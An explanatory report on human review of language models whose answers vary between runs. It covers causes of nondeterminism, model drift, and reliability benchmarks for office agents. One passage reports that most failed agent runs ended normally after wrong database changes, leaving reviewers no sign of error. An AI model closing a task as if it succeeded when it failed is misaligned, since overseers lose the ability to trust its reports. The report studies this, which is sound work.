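# Human review of language models whose answers vary from run to run

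## What is a human reviewer for, and what changes when the model's answers vary?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which token, a word or part of a word, is likely to come next. The predictions are based on the very large body of writing on which its developers trained it. The user supplies a prompt, which is the question or instruction plus whatever the organisation adds to it, such as standing rules, documents or the details of a case. A run is one complete generation of an answer from that prompt. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights* (2025) describes these systems as probabilistic and warns that nothing guarantees their responses are correct. A second run from exactly the same prompt can also produce a different answer, partly because the software usually picks each token with an element of chance. Run-to-run variation means the differences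 between answers when the prompt, model version and settings stay the same.

Organisations that use such models for serious work often require a person, called a human in the loop, to approve, change or reject the output before it takes effect. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines this person as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. The paper also calls this definition misleading, because people affect these systems in many other ways, such as by designing or buying them. The narrow definition is still the useful one here because it describes someone who must decide what to do with one answer.

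### A caseworker and a claim

By March 2026 Nevada's employment agency was preparing to use a Google-run tool on appeals against unemployment-benefit decisions. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool goes through the material from the hearing, checks the relevant law and can issue a ruling in five minutes. A state employee called a referee must then approve the ruling. The contract requires a 90 percent success rate, with state workers judging whether each ruling is correct. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have also invested in AI that analyses food-assistance cases and flags possible problems.

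Suppose a benefits caseworker opens a claim and finds a language model's recommendation to refuse it, followed by three paragraphs of reasons that cite the claimant's payslips and the income rule. She reads the reasons, finds them sensible and approves the refusal. If the office had run the same model on the same file ten times, seven runs would have recommended refusal and three would have recommended payment, each with sensible-looking reasons. The caseworker has no way of knowing this, because the office generated only one answer.

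### What she is there to do

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might want a human in the loop to play. Some have little to do with accuracy, such as protecting the dignity of the person affected, slowing a process down or preserving a job. The researchers suspect that many humans in the loop are "stand-ins", present as proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. Run-to-run variation bears most directly on the roles of catching errors, supplying judgement that the model lacks, and carrying responsibility.

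Error-catching is the most familiar of these, and Crootof and colleagues illustrate it with Michigan's unemployment-fraud system, MIDAS. The system flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unmonitored and, when no reply came, started to take money from wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. Where a human reviewer did take part, 44 percent of the alleged frauds were still wrong. The cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest, so this isn't a clean experiment, but 44 percent is a dismal error rate for a process with a safeguard. Variation makes errors harder to catch because the mistake to look for can change from run to run. One draft might overlook a payslip while another misreads the income rule, so it isn't enough for the caseworker to learn the model's usual mistakes and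 watch for those.

A reviewer also needs judgement, because a recommendation can follow the general rule and still be wrong for the person concerned. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that calculates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is reasonable for most patients but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient can adjust. In the benefits office, a seven-to-three split might mean the claim is close, which is where a person's judgement ought to be most useful, or it might be noise. Either way, the caseworker never sees the split, so a refusal that came out seven times in ten looks the same on her screen as one that would have come out every time.

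A human reviewer may also be there to take responsibility for the decision. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person with the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision might legitimately answer for it. They contrast this with the "liability sponge", M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term for a human who takes the blame without any real ability to affect the outcome. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the destroyer USS John McCain, where a confusing navigation system let steering control pass between stations without the crew realising it. The ship then collided with another vessel in 2017, and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside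 the human's control, and that the law should avoid "scapegoating" the person involved.

A simple test of the caseworker's review is to ask whether she would also have approved a recommendation to pay if the model had happened to give one. If so, chance decided the claim, and her approval only shifted the blame.

### When review is meaningful

Meaningful review therefore needs a reviewer who can detect errors, has the authority to overrule the model, and does change outcomes when they should change. The first two conditions closely resemble two from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that an overseer is effective only with sufficient knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), the power to make a relevant difference ("causal power"), self-control and fitting intentions.

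A reviewer's ability to detect errors depends on expertise, time, and what the reviewer can see. In Nevada, an agency spokesperson said the human check takes between 10 and 30 minutes, while deciding an appeal without the tool takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours. A referee could therefore redo a simple appeal in full during the check but not a complicated one, although a referee who also conducted the hearing would already know a good deal about the case. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI in software development, proposes measuring detection directly by planting known faults in the work and counting how many the reviewer catches unaided.

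A reviewer with an "override" button may still lack authority. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", where a person only seems able to influence the system, as with a broken stop button or a workplace that disregards the person's actions by default. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that staff measured on throughput face no career penalty for overriding. A caseworker whose manager counts closed claims per day may be formally entitled to disagree with the model but have very little reason to do so. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) likewise argue in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that in military systems, neither nominal human presence nor a formal veto amounts to meaningful control.

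Why add effect on outcomes as a separate condition? Because a reviewer can have the knowledge and the authority and still let errors through. Attention drifts when the work is dull, which is what Sterz and colleagues mean by a failure of self-control, and some people just want to clear the queue. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, notes that review tends to decay into ceremonial sign-off when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent enough. None of this shows up in a job description, but it does show up in results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* puts the point bluntly: an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. If Nevada's tool performed exactly at its contractual 90 percent, a referee who signed 200 rulings should have met about 20 wrong ones, and a record of no changes would need explaining.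 (A high override rate proves nothing by itself, of course, since a reviewer can also replace right answers with wrong ones.)

### Four ways for two answers to differ

Suppose the claimant asks for a second look a month later, and this time the model's recommendation is to pay. The caseworker now knows that something is different but doesn't know what it is.

Two of the model's answers on the same claim may differ because of run-to-run variation, which occurs even when nothing has been changed. They may also differ because the office changed the configuration, meaning the prompt wording, settings, output format or tools it uses with the model. Someone in the IT department may have edited the instructions, for example. A third possibility is drift, a change in the system's answers over time, for instance because the provider updated the model. Finally, the facts may have changed, as when the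 claimant sends in a new payslip. Only this last kind of difference is desirable in itself, because the recommendation should change when relevant facts do, and a model that ignored the payslips would be consistent but useless.

The right response depends on why the answer changed. If there are new facts, someone needs to make a new decision. If the system has drifted, someone needs to test it again, and if the prompt was reworded, someone needs to justify the wording. Plain variation is harder to handle because there is no event to investigate.

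The sources of variation are hard to separate in practice. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. Over five unchanged runs, 5.42 percent of the questions changed topic at least once. Across eight reasonable configurations, 24.3 percent received more than one topic. Some of the difference may be due to drift rather than configuration, as Yorke acknowledges, because the unchanged runs took place about five months after the others, under a model name that did not fix the exact version.

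### Stable is not the same as right

Stability is how far answers agree across runs or configurations. Correctness is agreement with the truth, or with some accepted reference. A model can give the same wrong answer on every run, or a correct answer that changes on the next run. In every case in the table below, the model's recommendation on the caseworker's screen is to refuse.

| | Right on this run | Wrong on this run |
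|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | The claimant does not qualify, and nearly every run recommends refusal. A rerun would very likely agree, and rightly. | The claimant qualifies, yet nearly every run recommends refusal. This is a stable error, and a rerun would very likely repeat it. |
| **Unstable** | The claimant does not qualify. Seven runs in ten recommend refusal, and the caseworker happens to read one of the seven. | The claimant qualifies. Seven runs in ten still recommend refusal, and the caseworker reads one of those instead of one of the three correct ones. |

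The claim in the example belongs in the bottom row, but we can't tell which cell from the seven-to-three split, because the majority answer may be wrong.

Rerunning a model will not expose its stable errors. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a model that was given a riddle stating outright that a surgeon was a boy's father, and answered that the surgeon was his mother. This is probably because the internet is full of a similar riddle to which "mother" is the right answer. Such an error will probably recur, since the training text doesn't change between runs. Yorke found a comparable pattern across eight configurations, which all agreed with each other on 908 questions but disagreed with the human coders on 191 of those, about a fifth. The human coding is also open to dispute. When one MP asked about a refuge for women facing violence at home, the coders filed the question under law and crime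 and three of the eight configurations filed it under social welfare, and both choices seem defensible.

An average accuracy figure hides all this. Suppose two tools each meet Nevada's 90 percent. Tool A is right on every run for 90 appeals out of 100 and wrong on every run for the other ten. Tool B is right nine times in ten on each of the 100 appeals. These tools pose different problems for a referee. Rerunning an appeal through Tool A won't expose its errors, although an experienced referee might learn which sorts of appeal it gets wrong. Tool B is equally error-prone on every appeal, so there is no such pattern to learn, but ten independent runs on any one appeal would include at least one wrong answer about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real tools presumably make both kinds of error.

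### What one approval is worth

Unlike a language model whose answers vary, a calculator or a fixed scoring formula, such as one that gives points for income and dependants, returns the same answer whenever the inputs are the same. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for UK government teams, calls rule-based systems largely predictable, and the tester's job there is to verify that all the rules and conditions are correct and complete. Once a caseworker has confirmed that the formula treats a certain set of facts properly, the result holds for every claimant with those facts until somebody edits the formula. If the formula is wrong, it is wrong for all of those claimants in the same way, so a reviewer can find the fault by checking any one of their cases.

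Approving the model's refusal gives her nothing of the kind. If three in ten is the long-run rate and runs are independent, the next claimant with an identical file has a 30 percent chance of a recommendation to pay. Any two claimants with that file have a 42 percent chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) of getting opposite recommendations. This weakens one of the main selling points of automation, that it treats like cases alike. Nevada's account of its appeals tool, published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, lists more consistent application of the law across cases as an aim. Whether the tool achieves this depends on how stable its rulings are, which a 90 percent success rate doesn't measure.

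Rerunning the model once might not alert the caseworker either. If the first answer was a refusal, the second would also be a refusal 70 percent of the time, and she would probably feel reassured.

Her only way to keep the variation from harming this claimant is to work out the claim from the file herself before relying on the recommendation. Her decision then rests on the evidence, whichever answer the model happened to produce. But this uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, and it feels unnecessary after a run of good recommendations. Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator and critic of the appeals tool, expects that to happen. He told The Nevada Independent, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

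*LAAF* distinguishes the reviewer who checks each output from a supervisor who monitors the system's behaviour in aggregate, an arrangement often called "human on the loop". The supervisor might be better placed than the caseworker to notice variation, because it shows up only across multiple runs. But even the supervisor will usually miss it if the office keeps only one answer per claim, because a log of single runs on different claims rarely contains two answers to the same question.

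## Why does a model give different answers to the same question?

Some of the variation behind the caseworker's seven-to-three split is deliberate, because the software picks each token partly at random. The rest comes from how a hosted service shares its computers among many customers, and it can persist after someone turns off random selection.

### From scores to words

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the standard formula for the conversion, the softmax:

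pᵢ = e^(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T)

Here yᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over every candidate token. T is the temperature, the setting that controls how strongly the choice favors the most probable tokens.

Suppose the model has written "The claimant's income is" and only two tokens are in contention, "above" with a score of 2.0 and "below" with a score of 1.5. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39 and 4.48, so "above" gets 62 percent and "below" gets 38. At temperature 0.5 both scores double before the exponential, which widens the gap, and the split becomes 73 to 27. At 0.1, "above" gets more than 99 percent. Temperature zero would mean dividing by zero, so the software skips the formula and always takes the token with the highest score. (Two related settings, top-p and top-k, remove unlikely tokens from the draw altogether.)

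One draw can matter a great deal because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next. Once the text contains "above", the most likely continuation explains why the claimant fails the income test, whereas after "below" it explains why she passes. In both versions every sentence follows from the one before, so the caseworker finds the reasons sensible whichever recommendation the model gives.

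Small chances of picking a less likely token also add up over a long answer. If the top token had a 99 percent probability at every step, only about 5 percent of 300-token answers would consist entirely of top tokens (0.99³⁰⁰). Most substitutions would change only the phrasing, but some would replace a word like "above" and change the meaning.

### Why temperature zero often fails

Hosted services often return different answers to the same question even when the user sets the temperature to zero or fixes the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, so that the same draws come out every time. Either setting should in principle give identical answers, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a "best effort" at repeating a response when the user fixes the seed.

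The variation starts with rounding in the model's arithmetic. Computers store most of the numbers inside a model in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. A machine that keeps three digits can therefore get two different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4, depending on which numbers it adds first. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds the correct total, 1,008, to 1,010.

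Real machines keep more digits, but the effect remains. Horace He examined it in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. In one demonstration, he added eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

A model computes each token's score through a long series of sums with rounding, so changing the order of addition can alter the score's last digits. This usually has no effect at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token, because a rounding error won't close the gap between 2.0 and 1.5. But if two tokens score 2.00001 and 2.00000, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the model then picks the other token.

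A GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, has many cores that finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that this mostly doesn't explain why the order of additions changes when the prompt is the same, although it is a common explanation. When the same large matrix multiplication ran 1,000 times on one GPU, every result matched to the last bit, and generating text normally involves no additions that depend on which core finishes first. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on AI-written GPU programs, also reports that such additions are uncommon in modern models.

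The more important cause is batching. A service processes requests from several customers together, and its kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU) divide up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. With a large batch, a kernel might add a row of 1,000 numbers in one sequence. With a small batch, it might split the row into four blocks of 250 to use idle cores, then add the four subtotals. The caseworker's answer can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment. Replaying all of their requests along with hers would reproduce the answer, but the caseworker has no way to do that.

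Other customers' requests can affect an answer more directly in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking a provider's outputs, explains that the choice of sub-network can depend on the other requests in the batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also significantly change the responses.

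### Making a thousand answers identical

To test how much batching matters, Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The experiment shows how easily answers diverge, but since both birthplaces are correct, it doesn't show how often diverging answers are wrong.

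The fix was to make the kernels batch-invariant, meaning they add each request's numbers in the same order however many other requests are present. For matrix multiplication, this meant using one procedure for every batch size. For the attention step, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, it meant fixing the size of the blocks and letting their number vary. For instance, a row of 1,000 numbers always becomes three blocks of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

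The deterministic version was slower. On a smaller model with one GPU, a job of 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. The improved version still took about 60 percent longer than the ordinary software, although nobody had put much effort into optimising the code, according to the post.

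Developers of serving software soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on the same work, for SGLang, a widely used open-source server. But *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request that needed a deterministic answer joined ten that didn't, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and output fell by 56 percent. The paper suggests that this may be why operators largely reserve deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

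Methods that need less compute may change that. *CoRun* (2026) reports that most of the ordinary kernels it examined already give a token the same result anywhere in a batch, provided the batch keeps the same shape, so padding batches to a standard shape can prevent much of the variation. However, *Vosti* (2026) points out that the scheduler and the cache decide what data reaches the kernels, so a change to either can undo the guarantee of identical results.

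### An early measurement

Atil and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of the problem before these fixes. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and Mixtral-8x7B ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, including college mathematics, professional accounting and European history. Although they set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed, accuracy still varied between runs, by up to 15 percent on some tasks.

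An overall score can stay fairly steady while individual answers change, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. GPT-4o answered 100 college mathematics questions ten times each, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and gave the same answer every time on only half of them. It was right at least once on 88 questions and right every time on 44. Running each question only once would have produced a single score somewhere between those two figures.

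The wording varied much more than the answers. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4o picked the same option in all ten runs 99.6 percent of the time but wrote exactly the same text only 36.8 percent of the time, though a human reader would hardly notice the difference. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) similarly distinguishes technical non-determinism from a process whose outcome varies, and argues that an organisation can prevent varying outcomes without eliminating technical non-determinism. For example, ten refusals in different words would at most inconvenience the caseworker.

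Two of the study's findings fit the batching explanation. When Atil and colleagues ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs, without the usual optimisations for speed, it gave the same results every time. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, had the least stable answers on seven of the eight tasks when the prompt included worked examples, but on only three without them, so this second piece of evidence is weak. The researchers couldn't inspect the hosted services and said they could only speculate about the cause. All five models are now obsolete, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

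### Longer reasoning, searches and tools

Many newer models generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives a small early difference more room to grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that in reasoning models, rounding differences in the first tokens can lead to different chains of thought and change the accuracy of the result. Atil and colleagues had already found that longer outputs are less stable. The amount of reasoning may also vary. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 determines when and for how long to reason, and users cannot turn the reasoning off.

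Searches and other tools add a different kind of variation. Two runs may send different queries to a search engine, or the same query may return different pages an hour later. The model is then working from different material, so the second run is not a strict repeat even though the caseworker typed nothing new. An organisation can limit this by restricting the sources. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced healthcare configurations that search a dedicated index of medical sources. The queries may still differ, though, and an index can change too.

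Instability also compounds when a system works in several steps. Atil and colleagues calculate that if four classification steps in a row are each 95 percent stable and fail independently, the whole sequence will be stable only about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴).

### When the model itself changes

Drift happens when the provider changes the system behind a model's name. *PromptResponse* (2026) reports the best-known early case, in which Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 percent in March 2023 to 51 percent in June.

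Some model names are meant to refer to different models over time. OpenAI regularly replaces the model behind "chat-latest", and did so in August, October and November 2026. The model can also change when the name specifies a version. On October 8, 2026, Google began automatically routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so an office that had specified 3.7 would have received answers from 3.8 without changing its code.

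Repairing a fault can also change a model's answers. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and advised customers who relied on images to run their evaluations again. If a benefits office was sending photographs of payslips to one of these models, the recommendations it received might have changed on the day of the fix, even though the model's name stayed the same. Although the fix was an improvement, test results from the week before no longer described the system in use.

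Both companies published these changes, but nothing on the caseworker's screen shows that the model is different.

The usual safeguard is to request a dated version of a model, which the provider promises not to change. Such versions are becoming harder to find in some places. OpenAI lists GPT-5.5 under both a plain name and a dated one, but lists GPT-6 Astra only under its plain name. An undated model may stay the same for months, but users can't confirm this from the name alone. Dated versions also expire. Anthropic scheduled the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on November 30, 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*, and its *Model deprecations* page explains that requests to a retired model fail.

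### Which controls users still have in late 2026

Setting the temperature to zero never guaranteed identical answers, and many leading models no longer allow it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, accepts no custom temperature or top-p. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both settings from requests to the GPT-6 family unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so users of those three models can control the temperature only if they turn off reasoning.

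Anthropic warns that requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can return an error if they set temperature, top-p or top-k. The older Sonnet 4.6 still accepts these settings. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* says that the model's temperature must be set to 1.0 or left unset. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI also fixes the temperature on its hosted version of Kimi K2.6.

Google's approach carries the most risk for an inattentive office. From Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, Google treats temperature, top-p and top-k as obsolete. Its service currently ignores them, and future generations will reject them with an error. A benefits office whose software has specified temperature zero since 2024 could upgrade, see no error message and still believe it had turned off the randomness. To make answers more deterministic, Google recommends explicit rules in the standing instructions,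 and Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* suggests using the reasoning level and a fixed output format. These measures change the probabilities, which may well make answers more alike, but the model still draws from them at random.

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines keeps all these controls and can also choose the kernels, but it has to maintain the machines.

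### What engineering can remove

Even without a temperature setting, an office has several ways to make answers repeatable.

| Measure | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version | Drift from model updates, for as long as the provider keeps the version running | The random draw, batch effects, and a forced change on retirement |
| Fixed seed, where available | Differences due to the random draw | Rounding differences, which can still tip a close choice |
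| Stored answer | All variation when exactly the same request comes in again | The chance in the first run, and any request that differs by even one character |
| Deterministic kernels, with a fixed seed or temperature zero | Batch effects, on the same hardware and software | Slower service, and differences in what searches or tools return |

Repeatability lets an auditor reproduce the recommendation a claimant received, and lets a tester see whether changing the prompt made a difference. Storing answers is the easiest measure to adopt because it works with any provider. But if the office stores the first answer to the claim that the model recommends paying in three runs out of ten, it has a 30 percent chance of storing a recommendation to pay, which it will then return every time.

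At temperature zero, a model doesn't necessarily give the answer it gives most often in ordinary runs. Suppose the model begins its reasoning with income in 60 percent of ordinary runs and with savings in the other 40. After starting with income it recommends refusal 55 percent of the time, and after starting with savings it recommends payment 95 percent of the time. Across all runs, 65 percent recommend payment (0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.95). At temperature zero the model always takes the likelier option at each step, so it starts with income and recommends refusal on every run. If the claimant does qualify, the model is now wrong every time instead of 35 percent of the time.

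Deterministic inference would also have removed a warning sign. Ten ordinary runs would have given conflicting answers about the claim, whereas ten deterministic runs would all have given the same one. This lends some support to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against deterministic inference and for keeping the variability. An office could get both benefits by sampling several answers for testing and keeping a single reproducible one for the record.

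Unlike a scoring formula, a deterministic model can treat like cases differently, because it processes the entire file, including the name, the address and the order of the documents. Two claimants in identical circumstances are therefore different inputs, and determinism guarantees only that each will get the same answer every time the model processes her unchanged file.

The same applies to the wording of the prompt, which also affected the topic labels in Yorke's study. If one office asks whether the claimant qualifies and another asks whether there are grounds to refuse, a deterministic model could recommend payment in the first and refusal in the second every time.

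## How much do the answers of current models vary?

How much answers vary depends mostly on the task. The best models of late 2026 answer easy questions correctly on almost every run, but on office work that takes several steps, the same model often succeeds on one run and fails on the next. A seven-to-three split like the one on the caseworker's claim would be unusual for a simple sum but not for a change to a hotel booking or an insurance policy.

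### Two ways to score repeated runs

Most published test scores give the share of tasks that a model gets right on a single run, known as pass@1. Researchers who run each task several times can report two more figures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all k runs are correct. If the model has the same probability p of being right on every run, and the runs are independent, the formulas are short:

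pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Suppose a model gets a task right 90 percent of the time and someone runs it four times. The chance that at least one run is right (pass@4) is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99 percent, while the chance that all four are right (pass^4) is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent.

Which figure matters depends on whether anyone can recognise a right answer. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can generate four programs and keep one that works, so a high pass@4 is useful. The caseworker has no such test, so if four runs give her three refusals and one payment, knowing that at least one is almost certainly right doesn't help her much.

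Neither figure can be calculated from a model's average score alone, because the average hides differences between tasks (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*). A system that is right 90 percent of the time on every task has a pass^4 of 66 percent. A system that is always right on half its tasks and right 80 percent of the time on the other half also averages 90 percent, but its pass^4 is 70 percent, or (1 + 0.8⁴) / 2. Tool A in the Nevada example, which was always wrong on the same ten appeals in 100, scores 90 percent on both pass^4 and pass@4. For a given average, pass^k is higher when the errors are concentrated in fewer tasks.

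Testers have to estimate p from a limited number of runs. If a model gets 18 out of 20 runs right, the obvious estimate of pass^20 is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. Milletarì and Kundu show that this method gives results that are too high on average. The unbiased estimate is the share of possible sets of k observed runs that contain no failure. Here the only set of 20 contains two failures, so the estimate is zero.

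A model that gets a task right in five runs out of five may still get it wrong on other runs. If it is right 90 percent of the time, it will get all five right 59 percent of the time.

More runs don't make up for too few tasks. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, the average success rate over 20 tasks with 20 runs each had a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks would have given a misleadingly small error of 2.5 points. An agency that tests its tool 20 times on each of 20 files learns a good deal about those files but not much about the rest of its caseload.

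### Easy questions, asked again

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of how reliably models do things most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts involving text and pictures. In one, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

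On a single run, the top five models got 96 to 98 percent of the prompts right. When Kelly and colleagues required models to succeed consistently across repeated runs and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8 percent. Faisal attributes the best score, 92.4 percent, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Rojas (2026) notes in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that none of Google's own models came first.

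Some models did far worse. The least reliable one solved nearly every family at some point but only about 19 percent of them consistently. An office that chose a model because it once answered correctly could find it far less reliable than expected.

These figures don't measure the failure rate on easy questions in general, because the researchers included an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries. A random sample of equally easy questions would presumably give higher scores.

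The family score also combines two kinds of failure that matter differently to the caseworker. A model may fail a family because its answers to the same prompt vary from run to run, or because it always gets one of the variants wrong, in which case its answers could be perfectly stable.

73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. The overall score is therefore probably too pessimistic for an office that works from typed records, but it is more relevant to one that gives the model photographs of payslips.

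### Office work, twenty times over

Thinkingbox, a simulated workplace developed largely at Microsoft, comes closer to the caseworker's job. Li, Ko and colleagues used it in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) to test 18 models on 507 tasks in retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support and a consulting firm's staff support. In each task, the model talks to a simulated customer or employee, looks up records, applies a written policy and changes a database. To extend a payment deadline, it might have to check the customer's identity, work out the new date and update the account. Software then compares the database with the correct final state, and any wrong, missing or extra change counts as a failure.

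Each model attempted every task 20 times. The table gives the results for the six with the highest average success.

| Model | Average success on one run | Tasks passed on all 20 runs | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks failed on all 20 runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 102 | 347 | 58 |
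| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

(The counts are a better basis for comparison than the pass^20 percentages in the paper. The 47.5 percent given for Opus 5 is exactly 241 out of 507, but the figures for the other five are higher than their counts imply, apparently because they come from the estimate that runs high.)

Even the most reliable model failed more than half of the 507 tasks at least once. Kimi K3 passed 476 tasks at least once, more than any other model, which would suggest to anyone looking only at its best attempts that it could do almost all of them. But it passed only 68 on every run.

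The ranking also changes with the measure. GPT-6 Astra comes fifth on average success, seven points behind GPT-5.4, but second on tasks passed every time, with 231 to GPT-5.4's 128. Astra tends to either pass a task every time or fail it every time. About 70 percent of its failed runs were on tasks it never passed, compared with 26 percent for GPT-5.4. Trying again would therefore fix many of GPT-5.4's failures but relatively few of Astra's.

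It isn't obvious which of the two an office should prefer. GPT-5.4 gets more work right, but Astra's failures might be easier to plan for, if somebody could work out which kinds of task it can't do. (A task that Astra failed 20 times isn't necessarily a stable error, since the model may have gone wrong in a different way each time.)

Not all of this is run-to-run variation in the strict sense. The simulated customer is another language model, and its wording changes between runs, so the tested model doesn't always receive the same input. Li and colleagues also counted technical faults, such as a failed connection to the model, as failures. On the other hand, real customers would probably add to the variation, because they misremember things and change their minds, while the simulated ones are patient and stick to their facts. The tasks are invented, though their structure comes from real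 support cases, and Li and colleagues don't claim that they represent office work as a whole. They also ran the hosted reasoning models at medium effort, so the results may understate what some of those models can do.

The most worrying result for a reviewer is that a person who saw only the closing message of a failed run would often have had no reason to suspect a mistake. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and found that in 81 percent of them the model had changed something in the database and then ended the conversation normally.

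Training can make a model more reliable. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, on similar tasks and raised its average success rate from 51.7 to 60.8 percent. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model before and after training and found almost no difference in pass@20, the share of tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already sometimes do, rather than teaching it to do new ones.

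The trained version succeeded more often on 291 tasks and less often on 126, although many of these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

### Longer professional tasks

The same pattern appears in work that would take a professional much longer. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran each of five models five times on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark that covers 11 professional fields and uses automatic graders to score the finished work. They counted how many tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail.

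Eighteen percent of the tasks changed band with GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 percent with Claude Opus 5, 24 percent with Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, 28 percent with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 46 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rerunning the graders five times on the same piece of work gave an identical verdict for every task, so the graders did not cause the changes.

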